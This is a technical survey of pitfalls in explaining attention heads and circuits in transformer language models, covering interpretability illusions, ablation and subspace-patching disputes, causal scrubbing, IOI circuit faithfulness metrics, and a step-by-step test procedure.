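An early warning came from research on neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events, and those from novels described people taking out documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie.

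Each list suggested a clear meaning, but the meanings were unrelated. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in the activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region, and neighboring sentences within a region are similar, so the top sentences in almost any direction have something in common.

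Researchers have since found similar problems with attention heads. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which an earlier study of the IOI task had labeled a previous-token head. On 150 examples from a broad collection of text, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the top examples for Claude Haiku 3.5's answer selection head, although the head was named for answering them.

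Agreement with published labels is weak evidence too. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent that studies one head at a time, and found that the model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles without running any experiments. They therefore tried a test that needs no labels, in which they swapped the QK circuits of two heads, then separately their OV circuits, and measured how much the studied model's predictions changed. The change should be small if the two heads have the same function.

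The published IOI groups scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28, on a scale from −1 to 1 where higher scores mean that heads are more alike within groups than between them. The published groups for another task, involving colored objects, scored only 0.02. The test used examples from each task, so it can't show whether two heads also behave alike on other text.

### Ablations that change little

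Parallel heads and self-repair can hide the importance of a head or of a connection between components. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that fewer connections carry a behavior. In that paper, cutting all the connections of an IOI circuit reduced accuracy to 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. Yet only 15% of the circuit's connections mattered when cut one at a time. These figures are medians over eight models.

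Changing what replaces a head's output doesn't solve the problem. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by their individual ablation effects, using four replacements. Depending on the replacement, the ranking placed a documented backup name mover above another head 60% to 75% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their conditional score, which first removes the name movers, did so 94% to 97% of the time with the same replacements.

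### The dispute over subspace patching

Patching can also produce an effect that the model does not normally produce at that place. The risk is greatest when researchers patch only part of an activation. Let a be a component's activation on one input and b its activation on another. Patching b along a unit vector v gives

b + (v · a − v · b) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a direction v along which patching changes the model's answer in the desired way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the model does not necessarily use such a direction.

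Their example is a network with three hidden units. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x), and the output is the third unit plus twice the second. Because the second unit is always 0, the output is always x and comes entirely from the third unit. The table shows the results of patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| Part patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
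| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Sum of the first two units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Difference between the first two units | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero in normal use. The patch produces the apparent success in the third row by using variation in the first unit to switch on the second.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the position signal of the IOI task in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Patching one direction there removed 46.7% of the logit difference, but patching the whole MLP activation increased the logit difference by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the effect fell to 13.5%. In the residual stream after layer 8, patching a learned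 direction removed 140.7% of the logit difference, so the model favored the wrong name on average. After the same check, the effect was still 127.5%. They believe the model uses this second direction.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They showed that the third unit of the small network, the real route, fails the same check. When you remove the part of its direction that the output weights ignore, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. They also pointed out that the MLP patch changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they considered a failure to find anything.

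Wu and colleagues then looked for the position signal in the heads of layer 8. No direction in any single head could change the preferred name, so every head scored 0%. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 together changed it in less than 20% of cases, compared with about 48% for the output of the whole attention layer. They concluded that the signal is spread over the heads, which is probably right. But a head that scores 0% may still carry some of the signal, because a head that supplies only a fifth of what is needed to change the answer also scores 0%.

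Later studies have mostly supported the practical warning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activations unlike any that occur naturally. Such activations can be harmless, but in constructed examples they triggered hidden pathways that seemed to confirm the researcher's hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) planted hidden pathways in pretrained models and found that optimized interventions relied on these pathways when they were easier to use.

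Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compared learned directions with patching the whole state at the same place, which involves no learning. They proved that the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. In the table above, the three parts change the output by 4, 4 and −4, and the whole changes it by 4. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

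In six small models, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 places. In one movie review, patching the whole state at a verb moved the answer by 9% of the effect of replacing the entire input, while patching the learned direction moved it by 86%. At 4,300 places, patching the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when the researchers patched it along with another part of the sentence. When they trained a direction to match the whole state's effect instead of to produce the desired answer, most of the excess effect disappeared.

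Much of the excess depended on where later heads attend. Freezing later attention patterns removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the whole-state effect. Patching a learned direction can make a later head attend more to the patched position, even if that head reads none of the change that naturally occurs there. A researcher who relied on the learned patch might therefore credit the head with a connection that the model doesn't normally use.

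The comparison would not flag the misleading direction in the small network, because that direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz also leave open whether a map of successful patches should show where an intervention works or the route the model itself uses. Much of the original disagreement was about that choice.

### Causal scrubbing of induction heads

An explanation of a head also includes claims about its inputs, including which ones don't matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces the test mentioned earlier, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant activations with activations from another text.

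*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer, on tokens after which induction is often useful. The model's loss on these tokens rose from 0.160 to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

The simple hypothesis is the textbook account, in which an induction head's queries and values come only from token embeddings, and its keys come only from a previous-token head. Testing one input at a time showed where it failed:

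| Claim tested | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Values come only from embeddings | 90% |
| Keys come only from the previous-token head | 79% |
| Queries come only from embeddings | 51% |
| All three together | 35% |

The researchers then added inputs that the simple account leaves out. First-layer heads often attend to the current token and so transform its representation before the induction heads read it. Including each first-layer head's average attention to the current and previous tokens raised the total to 62%. Letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, which suggests that the heads match more than one token.

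Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which has about the same effect as attending only to the current one. Treating them this way raised the total to 86%, though the post's introduction gives 89%. Another version reached 91% by running these three heads and the previous-token head normally, but it makes fewer specific claims about what they do.

The induction label passed this test, but the simple account of the heads' inputs failed it. Few explanations have been tested this strictly. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found one condition of causal scrubbing much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, even in models designed to be easier to interpret.

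### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a whole circuit. Let M be the model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference on the IOI task when the heads in X run normally and the rest are mean-ablated. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit without a set of heads K.

| Criterion | Requirement | Result for the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
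| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | 0.46 below 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% |
| Completeness | F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K) for every set K in the circuit | Differences of up to 3.09 |
| Minimality | For each head, there is some K after whose removal that head still matters | Every head changes F by at least 1% of 3.56 |

A circuit can be faithful but incomplete when a model has two parallel routes to the answer. A circuit that contains only one route is perfectly faithful, but removing that route from both the circuit and the model leaves only the model able to answer correctly.

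The IOI results show the same problem. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers differed from the model by only 0.1, making it at least as faithful as the full circuit by this measure. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class such as the name movers, showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete.

The full circuit passed those checks. Wang and colleagues then ran a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time to maximize the difference between the circuit and the model. It found sets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original 3.56, and the smaller circuit did about as badly. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not explain them. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets, too many to check them all.

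A set of heads can also perform well alone without being important in the full model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which uses circuits to adapt models to languages with little training data, reports such a set in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The set kept high accuracy when all other heads were set to zero, but removing it did much less damage than removing the circuit the study had identified. Redundancy could explain this, or setting the other heads to zero could have removed some that were interfering.

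### Scores that depend on the ablation

The 87% figure also depends on how Wang and colleagues ablated the other heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) evaluated the same circuit with other reasonable ablation methods.

| Change to the method | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole outputs | Higher, with a median well above 100% at the circuit's own token positions |
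| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though not significantly so for connections |
| Ignore which token positions the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. Under a single method, scores varied widely between sentences, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

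Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They illustrate this with a tiny model that computes the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only information about position. Resample ablation leaves that information intact, because positions are the same in every text, so the circuit can omit the connection. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit has to include it. Similarly, only zero ablation requires the circuit for the IOI task to work out that a name comes next.

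The choice of ablation can greatly change a circuit's score. *Circuit Condensation* selected its circuits with a form of resample ablation. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in two models, while one in a third model still scored 0.92. Researchers now often check whether their results depend on the type of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main experiments with both mean and zero ablation. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) measures how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes across replacements, without assuming that one circuit is correct for all of them.

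### Why single heads are still worth studying

Studying one head takes little work. Haklay and colleagues' agent needed an average of 14 tool calls and between four and five rounds of experiments per component. Studying one head is also a good way to find hypotheses. Luger and colleagues first suspected same-set suppression while browsing one head's attention patterns, then confirmed it on new sentences.

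Some accounts of heads have also held up under intervention, including copy suppression in head 10.7 and the role of the concordance heads. Another comes from *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), which studies prompts where every sum is one too high. Ablating the heads that supply the extra one made the model give the ordinary sum in every test, whether the ablation used zeros, means or replacements chosen for each prompt. This account covers a group of heads on a narrow task, so it doesn't show what any of them does on other tasks.

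A wrong explanation of a head can cause mistakes when people prune, edit or monitor a model. Someone who prunes a model may remove a head that seems idle but serves as a backup. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a small change in its weights. An edit can therefore change a fact by activating a dormant pathway, even in a layer that doesn't store the fact, so a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored. A monitor that relies on a head's label could miss cases that the label doesn't cover.

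### A test procedure

The following steps test an explanation of one head, starting with the cheapest check.

1. Run the head on the full data distribution. Use text from several sources, include moderate and weak activity as well as the strongest examples, and record how often the label fits.
2. Trace the inputs upstream. Test the queries, keys and values separately by replacing everything that the explanation treats as irrelevant with activations from another text. If the behavior changes, the explanation has left out an input.
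3. Trace the readers downstream. Patch the head's output separately along its routes to later heads, to MLPs and to the logits. The induction heads in the IOI circuit show why this matters, since the S-inhibition heads use their output as a position.
4. Ablate heads jointly. Remove the head alone, then together with heads that attend or write in similar ways, and use more than one kind of replacement. If the head matters much more once another head is gone, it may be a backup.
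5. Repeat the ablation with later components frozen. Freeze attention patterns and MLP outputs separately, since freezing everything would leave only the direct effect. The difference from the ordinary ablation shows how much of the result comes from the response of later components. For a patch along a learned direction, also compare the effect with that of the whole state.
6. Predict held-out cases. Write down what the head or the model should do on new inputs before running them.

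Wang and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind on the whole IOI circuit. The circuit finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, so repeating the correct name as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the wrong name, "John", the rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause.

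The prediction was correct, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the proposed explanation did not cover. A stronger test would use inputs for which that explanation and a plausible alternative predict different answers.
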